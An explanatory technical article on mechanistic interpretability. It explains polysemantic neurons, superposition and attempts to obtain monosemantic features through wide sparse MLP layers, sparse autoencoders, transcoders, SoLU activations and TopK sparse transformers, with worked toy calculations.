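# Training sparse MLP layers and sparse attention replacements to obtain monosemantic features

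## Polysemantic neurons and the proposal for wider, sparser layers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts and their computations produce its outputs. In a language model, the obvious parts to study are neurons and attention heads, but a single neuron or head usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. One proposed remedy is to build a wider layer, with many more parts, and train it so that only a few are active on any input, in the hope that each part will then have one meaning. Most of this work concerns MLP layers, and attention has proved harder to treat this way.

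### The transformer block

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each block of the model adds to it twice, first through an attention layer and then through an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). If one leaves out the normalisation steps, a block computes

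$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from separate parts.

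The MLP layer processes each position separately. For an input vector $x$ it computes

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the $d$ numbers of $x$ to a longer list, the hidden layer. The function $\sigma$ is applied to each entry separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ then maps the list back to $d$ numbers. Each entry of the hidden layer is a neuron. Neuron $i$ has activation $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, and it adds $a_i v_i$ to the output, where $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron therefore responds to one direction in the input and adds a multiple of another direction to the output. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions.

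An attention head moves information between positions. Its QK part (for query and key) compares the current position $t$ with each position $t'$ that it can draw on, and turns the comparisons into weights $A_{t,t'}$ that sum to one:

$$A_{t,t'} = \operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_{t'})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

An attention head's OV part (for output and value) determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The head adds $\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V h_{t'}$ to the residual stream at position $t$. The weights $A_{t,t'}$ for a whole text form the head's attention pattern. An attention layer sums the outputs of several heads.

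### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "text in French". Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly as a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects what the model does with it. Most methods assume that this structure is a direction, so an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ of feature directions $\phi_i$. The survey lists known exceptions and treats the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

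Single neurons in an MLP's hidden layer seem like natural carriers of features because the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, whereas the residual stream has no such preferred axes. A neuron would be easy to interpret if it activated strongly on the word "blue" and almost nowhere else, and if raising or lowering its activation pushed the model's output towards or away from blue things. Such a neuron is monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, a neuron might activate equally strongly on the word "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. By the survey's definition, it is polysemantic if changing its activation also alters the model's behaviour on both subjects.

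The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting them overlap. For example, a hidden layer of two neurons could represent three features by marking French text with the activations $(1, 0)$, a date with $(0, 1)$ and a chess move with $(1, 1)$. Both neurons are then polysemantic, since the first responds to French and chess and the second to dates and chess. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because a date in a French text also produces $(1, 1)$, which later layers cannot distinguish from a chess move.

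It is still an open question whether superposition causes polysemantic neurons in large language models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such neurons, but Barez and colleagues note that finding them does not establish the hypothesis. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when the features do not outnumber them.

Whether a unit seems polysemantic also depends on what the observer knows. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its activation rises both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, so the observer concludes that the direction is polysemantic, although it represents only entropy. Some units that seem polysemantic may therefore have a single meaning that nobody has recognised.

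### Why this obstructs the tracing of computations

To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model's components and their connections that accounts for it. Much early work used whole attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* that these nodes are too coarse. They reason that a model has relatively few of them, so each inevitably matters to many computations and often plays a different role in each.

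Breaking a model down into single neurons does not help much if the neurons are polysemantic. Suppose the "bank" neuron feeds a later part of the model that completes sentences about loans. The connection is real, but it also carries activity caused by text about rivers. Someone who sees the neuron active cannot tell which meaning it represents, and setting it to zero as a test disrupts both.

A second, converse difficulty is that one feature involves many neurons. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the paper that followed the post, interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To find out how an earlier feature influences a later one, a researcher has to add up its effects through all these neurons. The effect through neuron $i$ depends on where $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ lies on the curve of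 $\sigma$, and hence on everything else in the input. The researcher can calculate the total for one sentence, but it may be different for the next. The result is either a circuit too large to read or a local account that does not separate what happened on this input from what the layer does in general.

Attention has a similar problem. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) begins with an experiment on a small single-head transformer trained on two-digit addition. The model learned the task, but it spread the information about each token across all positions, and its algorithm was extremely hard to recover even in this simple case. The paper argues that this happens because ordinary training gives a model no incentive to use simple algorithms.

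### More units, few of them active

If training does not reward a readable solution, one can add a constraint that does. The proposal keeps the form of the MLP layer,

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, s(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

but gives it many more hidden units than the ordinary layer has, and chooses $s$ or the training objective so that most of them are zero on any one token. In the toy case a third neuron would be enough: French text, dates and chess moves could have one neuron each, and a date in a French text would no longer look like a chess move. Width only makes room for this arrangement, since a wide layer can still spread every feature over all its neurons. The limit on active units is supposed to discourage the spreading. In a narrow layer the same limit would leave few distinct combinations to work with, which is why the proposal asks for both at once.

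The unit can be anything that a sparse layer switches on and off, such as a neuron, an attention head or an expert (a small network that handles only some tokens). One preliminary update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, replaces an MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Each unit in that mixture is a whole linear map from the residual stream to a contribution to the layer's output.

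Researchers either train an entire model with sparse layers from the start or take a finished model and train a replacement layer, a separate sparse layer that imitates one of the model's own. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) draw a corresponding distinction between intrinsic design and post-hoc analysis. Their criterion is causal, in that a method is intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the model's own path from input to output, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Post-hoc tools approximate the computation from outside, which leaves a gap between the explanation and what the model does.

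A model trained sparse from the start does not have this gap, but it is a new model, and building in transparency has historically greatly reduced performance. Gao and colleagues think that recent designs have made this trade-off less severe. A replacement layer is used to explain an existing model, which people may already use, but it can be wrong about what the original layer does. If it is inserted into the model in place of the original layer, it does lie on the path to the output, but the model is then a hybrid, and an explanation of the hybrid holds for the original only as far as the copy is accurate. Some intermediate methods continue training a finished model under a sparsity constraint, which changes the model itself but avoids training one from scratch.

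The word "sparse" can also describe activations, weights, or attention patterns. With sparse activations, only a few units are non-zero on a given token, and the set of active units changes from token to token. With sparse weights, most entries of the matrices are zero for every input, so each neuron has few connections. With sparse attention patterns, each position attends to only a few others. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a layer with sparse activations can have dense matrices, and a head that attends to a single earlier token may still copy a mixture of unrelated features from it.

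### Methods of enforcing sparsity and ways of measuring it

The model for most of these techniques is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a wide sparse network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from those same activations. It encodes an activation vector $h$ as a long vector $z$ with few non-zero entries and decodes $z$ into an approximation $\hat h$. In the standard version, training minimises

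$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same architecture but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace that layer.

The second term of the formula is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations; a larger $\lambda$ means fewer active units. Researchers actually want to reduce L0, the number of non-zero entries, which they usually report as the average number of active units per token. They use L1 as a substitute because L0 gives no usable gradient, since a tiny change in an activation almost never changes the count. However, L1 also pushes down the activations of units that should be active (shrinkage), and a network can lower the penalty without becoming sparser by making $z$ small and the decoder's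 columns large. Researchers typically prevent this rescaling by fixing the length of the columns at one.

TopK avoids the penalty by keeping the $K$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report that values of $K$ between 32 and 150 are common in SAEs. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit across each batch of tokens, so a difficult token can use more units than an easy one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each unit and zeroes any activation below it.

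Two kinds of measure recur in the experiments. Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the replacement's output $\hat y$ and the original's output $y$. It is often divided by the variance of the original output to give the NMSE (normalised mean squared error), also called FVU (fraction of variance unexplained). An NMSE of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means the replacement is no better than always giving the average output. Replacement loss is how much the model's predictions worsen when the replacement is used. It can be measured as the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, or as the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Both reconstruction error and replacement loss are needed because errors of equal size can have very different effects on later layers.

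Neither measure concerns what the units mean. Dunefsky and colleagues used the average L0 as a proxy for interpretability and found the usual trade-off, in which sparser versions copy the layer less faithfully. But a layer can have a low L0 while its units remain polysemantic. The AutoInterp score comes closer to measuring meaning. A language model receives a description of a unit, generally written by a language model that has seen text on which the unit was active, and predicts where the unit will be active. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. However, a unit that responds to the word "bank" in any context is easy to describe and predict, whatever it does for the model. The score also does not test whether changing the unit changes the model's behaviour.

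### The question about attention

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published their post on transcoders on 30 April 2024. In a comment under it, Bushnaq wrote that he and others had been planning to train sparse MLPs of this kind that same week, and asked whether the three planned to do something similar for attention. He suggested replacing attention layers with wider ones under a sparsity penalty, "on the hypothesis that they'd then become more monosemantic". This is the most general form of the proposal, and it predicts only that the new layers would be more monosemantic than ordinary ones, not that each unit would have a single meaning.

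He also asked about training sparse MLPs at several layers in parallel, with a penalty to make the connections between them sparse as well. Sparse connections are a separate requirement because even if every unit in a layer had one clear meaning, each might still influence thousands of units in later layers, and a circuit made of such units would be hard to follow.

One of the authors answered no to both questions, but called both ideas potentially interesting. The author had already tried something similar to the suggestion about connections, without good results, and was fairly sure that another group in MATS, the research training programme that the post came from, was working on the attention problem. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, then pointed to his recently published work with Chris Mathwin and Dennis Akar on gated attention blocks, which he described as a kind of transcoder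 adapted for attention.

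## Why sparsity could give each unit one meaning, and when it would not

Most of the evidence for wider, sparser layers comes from small networks and artificial data. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check whether a unit matches one. In a toy network, they choose the features themselves and can count how many neurons respond to exactly one feature.

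### When features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress $n$ features into fewer dimensions, $m$, and then recover them. Each input $x$ lists the strengths of the $n$ features. A feature is absent with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

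and training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - \hat x_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Two features share dimensions when their columns are not at right angles.

When most features were present in most inputs, the network gave each of the $m$ most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. The same network without the ReLU never did this.

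The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why. Let each be present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network can represent only the first feature, with $W = (1, 0)$, or place the two at opposite ends of the axis, with $W = (1, -1)$. Ignoring the second feature gives an average squared error of $p/3$, since the mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is one third. With opposite ends, a feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because the ReLU turns the negative signal at the other output into zero. Errors arise only when both features are present, so the average squared error is $p^2/3$. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.003 with opposite ends and 0.033 with the second feature ignored. If both features are always present, it is better to represent one and output the average of the other, which gives an error of 1/12, compared with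 1/3 for opposite ends. Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt switch between such arrangements, both in trained networks and in their calculations.

Which features share a dimension depends on which ones occur together. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, while features that usually occurred together tended to get directions at right angles.

The hidden layer in these experiments, like the residual stream, has no preferred axes, so it has no neurons in the proper sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore also put a ReLU on the hidden layer and trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can serve only 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but many became polysemantic when the features were sparse. The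 neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron often had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so it would seem monosemantic to anyone who looked only at its strongest activations.

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from these toy models, but the loss rose. The penalty works because it is larger when a feature is spread over neurons with perpendicular output directions. Suppose a feature has to contribute a vector of length 1 to the output. One neuron with a unit-length output direction can supply it with an activation of 1. If $k$ such neurons with perpendicular output directions contribute equally, each has an activation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the activations sum to $\sqrt{k}$, so using four neurons instead of one doubles the penalty.

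The loss rises because features that shared neurons now need separate ones, and some don't get one. Elhage and colleagues expect a large increase in a language model of fixed width, because many of its features are very rare and so can share neurons with little interference. But they point out that the real constraint on a model is computation, not the number of neurons. If inactive neurons required no computation, one could split a polysemantic neuron into dedicated neurons that together fire no more often than the original did. This is the main theoretical reason to make a layer both wide and sparse.

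### More neurons and negative biases

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested the effect of width. They used 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 neurons, had to recover all 512 under a squared-error loss. They scored each neuron by switching on one feature at a time and dividing the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they counted any neuron scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic.

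Networks that differed only in learning rate (the size of the training steps) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were close to monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Because these solutions had the same loss, which one a network reached depended on the course of training.

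Each neuron adds a constant, its bias, to its input before the ReLU. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias probably filters out interference. The 512 feature directions cannot all be at right angles in 64 dimensions, so every active feature leaks a little into the inputs of neurons meant for other features. The negative bias keeps those neurons at zero until their input is large enough to outweigh it.

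Jermyn and colleagues turned this observation into a training method. They started all biases near −1, so that no neuron fired, and then let weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, raise the biases until the neurons began to fire and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. With this method, every learning rate produced a highly monosemantic network at a comparable loss. Their best network trained with an L1 penalty was about as monosemantic, but a strong penalty harmed performance and a weak one left more neurons polysemantic. Even with the bias method, about 65 neurons, roughly as many as the input had dimensions, remained polysemantic. Together they computed a linear correction to the network's confidence in its output.

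Layer width mattered most when the number of neurons was close to the number of features. The loss fell as the layer grew to 512 neurons, and widening it further mainly added monosemantic neurons. The networks with negative initial biases did slightly worse than the more polysemantic ones between 256 and 512 neurons, but slightly better above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons for its task.

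This is the clearest support for the hypothesis in a toy setting, but the setting is favourable. The task requires the network to output each feature separately, which language modelling does not. The result also depended on features being rare. When an average input contained about twice as many features as it had dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. On a second task, computing absolute values, a negative initial bias was not enough without slower decay or a higher learning rate. Wide layers also require more computation, and deleting connections at random to reduce it raised the loss substantially.

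Ample width does not guarantee monosemantic neurons either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the polysemantic neurons that Lecomte and colleagues observed to random initialisation combined with a sparsity penalty. The penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron, so two features that happen to start out strongest on the same neuron can both end up there.

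### The cross-entropy argument

The most serious objection came from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), written by a team at Anthropic that included Jermyn and Schiefer. The paper explains why the team gave up trying to build language models without superposition. They had expected such models to perform much worse, and would have accepted that for the sake of research. In several attempts they induced activation sparsity during training, to the point of allowing only one neuron to be non-zero at a time. This eliminated superposition, since a feature could no longer be a combination of neurons, but the neurons still did not become cleanly interpretable, and some were polysemantic without any superposition. The paper describes this outcome in words, without figures, and supports it with a small calculation.

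In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally frequent features that never co-occur. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other three quarters of cases. Its cross-entropy is then $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ nats (natural-log units). If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, so this polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

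The incentive can be far larger with a realistic number of tokens. For example, suppose two equally frequent features, A and B, never co-occur and each determine the next token, while an inactive layer leaves the model guessing uniformly over 1,000 tokens. The table shows the total loss for one case of A and one case of B.

| Arrangement | Prediction loss (nats) | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| No neuron fires | $2\ln 1000 = 13.8$ | 0 |
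| One neuron, for A alone | $0 + \ln 1000 = 6.9$ | 1 |
| One neuron, shared by A and B | $2\ln 2 = 1.4$ | 2 |
| Two neurons, one for each feature | 0 | 2 |

With only one neuron available, sharing it between features lowers the prediction loss by 5.5 nats and adds one firing. A sparsity penalty therefore prevents sharing only if it exceeds about 5.5 nats per firing. Above 6.9 nats, the total loss, including the penalty, is lowest if the neuron never fires. The penalty would have to fall between these two values to produce a monosemantic neuron, and the values depend on how much each feature improves the prediction, so no single penalty would suit all the features of a language model.

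Adding a second neuron changes the result because two dedicated neurons fire as often as one shared neuron and predict better. The penalty therefore does not favor merging them. In this example, the layer needs the extra width to represent A and B separately, and sparsity alone cannot replace it. The two neurons separate only because A and B require different predictions. If both led to the same next token, one shared neuron would predict perfectly with the same number of firings, and training would not favor separating them.

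Bricken and colleagues conclude that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent many features polysemantically rather than fewer features monosemantically. They do not believe that architectural changes can produce *fully* monosemantic language models. The argument supports this as long as features outnumber neurons, which is likely at any practical width because language has so many rare features. A wider sparse layer could still be more monosemantic than an ordinary one, since common features could each get a neuron while rare ones continued to share. How far this happens in practice can be tested in language models with sparsity built into their MLP layers, such as those with the SoLU activation function and the TopK Sparse Transformer.

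The objection is weaker for replacement layers, because these usually learn by minimising squared error. In the four-feature example, let the targets be vectors with a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. If the neuron fires on A alone, the squared error is zero for A and $\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ for each of the others, which averages 0.5. If A and B share the neuron, the error is $\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5$ in every case. The average errors are equal, but the shared neuron fires twice as often, so even a tiny penalty on firing favours the monosemantic arrangement. Bricken and colleagues make the general point that squared error need not favour polysemantic units, and they went on to train sparse autoencoders on finished models.

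### What a sparsity penalty rewards

Squared error removes one incentive to mix features, but the sparsity constraint can introduce others. Most of the evidence comes from SAEs. The same incentives should apply to transcoders, though perhaps to a different degree.

L1 shrinkage occurs even when every unit has the right meaning. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as a limited budget, from which larger activations consume more. Take a single feature of strength $c$ and a unit with the correct output direction, of length 1. Training chooses the activation $z$ that minimises

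$$(c - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad z = c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

as long as $c$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 disappears. Raising the activation to its correct value would reduce the error but increase the objective. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this.

A penalty on the number of active units can still change what the units mean. Suppose a model represents a comma as a general "punctuation" direction plus a part specific to commas, and represents periods and question marks in the same way. A faithful dictionary would have one unit for punctuation and one for each mark, so two units would be active on every comma. A single comma unit that includes the general part gives an equally good reconstruction with half as many active units, so it incurs a smaller penalty. This is called *feature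 splitting*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate units for commas, periods and question marks that leave no unit for punctuation in general, although the general feature may be the one the model uses. Splitting is easier in a wider dictionary because there is more room for specific units.

Splitting need not do much harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with one unit for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A researcher who wants "starts with L" can find both and combine them.

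They were more concerned about a partial form of splitting, which they named *feature absorption*. A general unit survives but stops firing in certain cases that a more specific unit covers. Their toy model had four features at right angles and an SAE with four units. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, just as the word "short" always starts with S. After this change, the unit for feature 0 fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the unit for feature 1 produced both features together.

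Combining two features in one unit lowered the SAE's L1 penalty. When both features are present with strength 1, separate units each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. One unit whose direction lies halfway between the features needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the input perfectly. A limit on L0 creates the same incentive, since one active unit replaces two. A shortage of units cannot explain the failure, because the toy model had only a few features, all linear and at right angles, and there was a unit for each.

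The "short" example comes from the Gemma SAEs, where one early-layer unit looked like a detector for words that start with S and fired on most of them, but not on "short". A unit specific to that word fired instead and supplied the missing information. Its output direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main unit's did, but it fired about five times as strongly. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from this unit's output, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and their results suggest that changing the width or sparsity does not eliminate it. Bricken and colleagues had already seen a similar case, in which a unit for Arabic script did not fire on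 the Arabic prefix for "the" and another unit fired in exactly those places.

Absorption is a problem for the hypothesis because both units seem monosemantic. "Words that start with S" describes the first unit well and would correctly predict most of its activity. But someone who used the unit as a detector would miss some cases without warning, and a circuit that passed through it would have unexplained gaps.

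A strong penalty can also merge specific features into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for this case, in which a single "fruit" direction replaces separate ones for apple, banana and pear. They calculate when the merger pays. Let $k$ specific features be active at once, and let each have a part of size $\alpha$ that the shared direction does not capture. One shared unit in place of $k$ saves $k-1$ charges of $\lambda$, but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ for each feature, so it is cheaper when

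$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

On artificial data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings they tried.

### Too few or too many active units

The squared error itself can reward mixing correlated features in one unit. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with fewer units than features merges correlated features, and that narrower SAEs do this more. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a similar thing happens when the SAE is wide enough but the limit on active units is too low.

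In their smallest experiment, five features were each present 40 per cent of the time, so an input contained two on average. One of them, feature A, tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution and reduced its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the units for the other four features each took on some of feature A. When feature A instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those units took on a negative amount of it.

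If the SAE cannot activate a unit for every feature present, it can reduce the resulting error on average by adding to each unit a little of another feature that is likely to be present at the same time. In a larger experiment, with 50 features and 11 present on average, an SAE restricted to an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73 with mixed units, compared with 4.88 for the correct units under the same restriction. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would favor the mixed units over the correct ones.

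Too many active units also led to mixing, but many units remained correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every unit was affected at an L0 of 5. An SAE that started with too high an L0 and came down to 11 still learned the right features, while one that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the units' output directions overlap, reasoning that units with shared ingredients point in similar directions. In SAEs with 32,768 units for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of units also detected known properties of text best at roughly that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is more useful for detecting a limit that is much too low than for finding the best value, since in some layers the overlap hardly changed over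 a wide range. At an L0 of 750 in one Gemma layer, some units seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that the same limit can be too loose for some units and too tight for others.

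## Training language models with sparse MLP activations

When a language model is trained with sparse MLP layers from the start, no one has to check whether a sparse copy matches an original. But the model can still lower its next-token prediction loss by using the same neuron for several features.

### Softmax Linear Units

An early attempt changed little more than the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from GeLU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU that is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid depends on one neuron at a time. They replaced it with a softmax over the whole hidden layer, which gives the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

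$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons in proportion to the exponentials of their inputs, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax is about (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) and the output is about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). SoLU also favours features represented by a single neuron. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps 95 per cent of its size, while (1, 1, 1, 1), a feature spread over four neurons, shrinks to a quarter. The layer is no wider than usual, and suppressed neurons have outputs close to zero but not exactly zero.

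SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. With this addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so a vector and a shrunken copy of it give the same result. This undoes part of the suppression. For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). Normalisation then turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). Someone who reads the activations before normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues did, sees a strong pattern in the first case and a weak one in the second, although the later layers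 receive the same vector in both. A feature spread thinly over many neurons can therefore reach the rest of the model at full strength, as long as no feature with its own neuron is active at the same time.

To measure interpretability, members of the team examined neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which was which. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and had one or two minutes to find an explanation. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from each kind of model at each of five model sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. With 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which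 could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two kinds, so the normalisation may account for some of the gain.

Some of the neurons were very specific. One fired on base64, which encodes binary data as letters and digits, and raised the probability of the mixed-case strings found in it. Three others responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

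But the test covered only strong activations. One member of the team sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. This check was informal and unblinded, but it fits the idea that other features get through as small activations. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top examples, especially when a method favours clean strong activations. SoLU does, so the rise to 60 per cent is weak evidence that the neurons are monosemantic.

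### The Sparse Transformer

TopK closes this loophole, because it sets the suppressed neurons to exactly zero and rescaling cannot recover them. The rule itself is old: k-winners-take-all networks date back to the 1980s, and *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) put a top-k step after the activation function of a transformer's MLP layers to save computation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined this step with much wider layers in order to obtain interpretable neurons. Each of their MLP layers computes

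$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

At most $K$ neurons are active at each position.

The models have five layers, eight ordinary attention heads per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Each MLP layer has $256M$ neurons, where $M$ is the width multiplier. Korznikov and colleagues trained 28 sparse models, one for each combination of seven widths (from $M=1$ to $M=64$) and four values of $K$ (8, 16, 32 and 64). They also trained a dense model without the TopK step at each width. They trained each model on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote with a small vocabulary.

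A neuron that never enters the top $K$ receives no gradient, so training can't reactivate this "dead" neuron. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights to neurons that had fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. This worked well except in the widest models. At $M=64$ and $K=8$, 22.9 per cent of the neurons were still dead at the end of training. They therefore chose $M=32$ and $K=8$ for their main model, which ended training with 3.5 per cent dead. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which about one in a thousand is active on any token.

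### The cost in width

Across the 35 models, the validation loss (the cross-entropy on unseen stories) roughly followed

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}.$$

The loss therefore falls when the layer is wider or more neurons are active. Holding $L$ constant as $K$ shrinks requires $M$ to grow in proportion to $K^{-0.015/0.038}$, or about $K^{-0.4}$. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 thus requires a layer $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$ times as wide. The ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents give a range of about 1.9 to 3 times.

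The formula accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in loss, but it is less precise about the effect of $K$ than this suggests. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss was 1.466. That error of about 0.025 is more than half the 0.044 rise in loss that the formula predicts at this width when $K$ falls from 64 to 8. All 35 models used the same random seed and data order. Repeated runs that varied these would show how much of the difference between neighbouring models is noise.

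The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models, so it also does not measure how much less efficient a sparse model is than a dense one. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had $M=4$, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. It also needs more computation, because finding the eight active neurons requires computing the inputs to all 8,192. For one MLP layer and one token, this takes about 2.1 million multiplications, compared with about 0.5 million for the whole layer of the dense model. Adding up the outputs of the eight active neurons takes very little computation.

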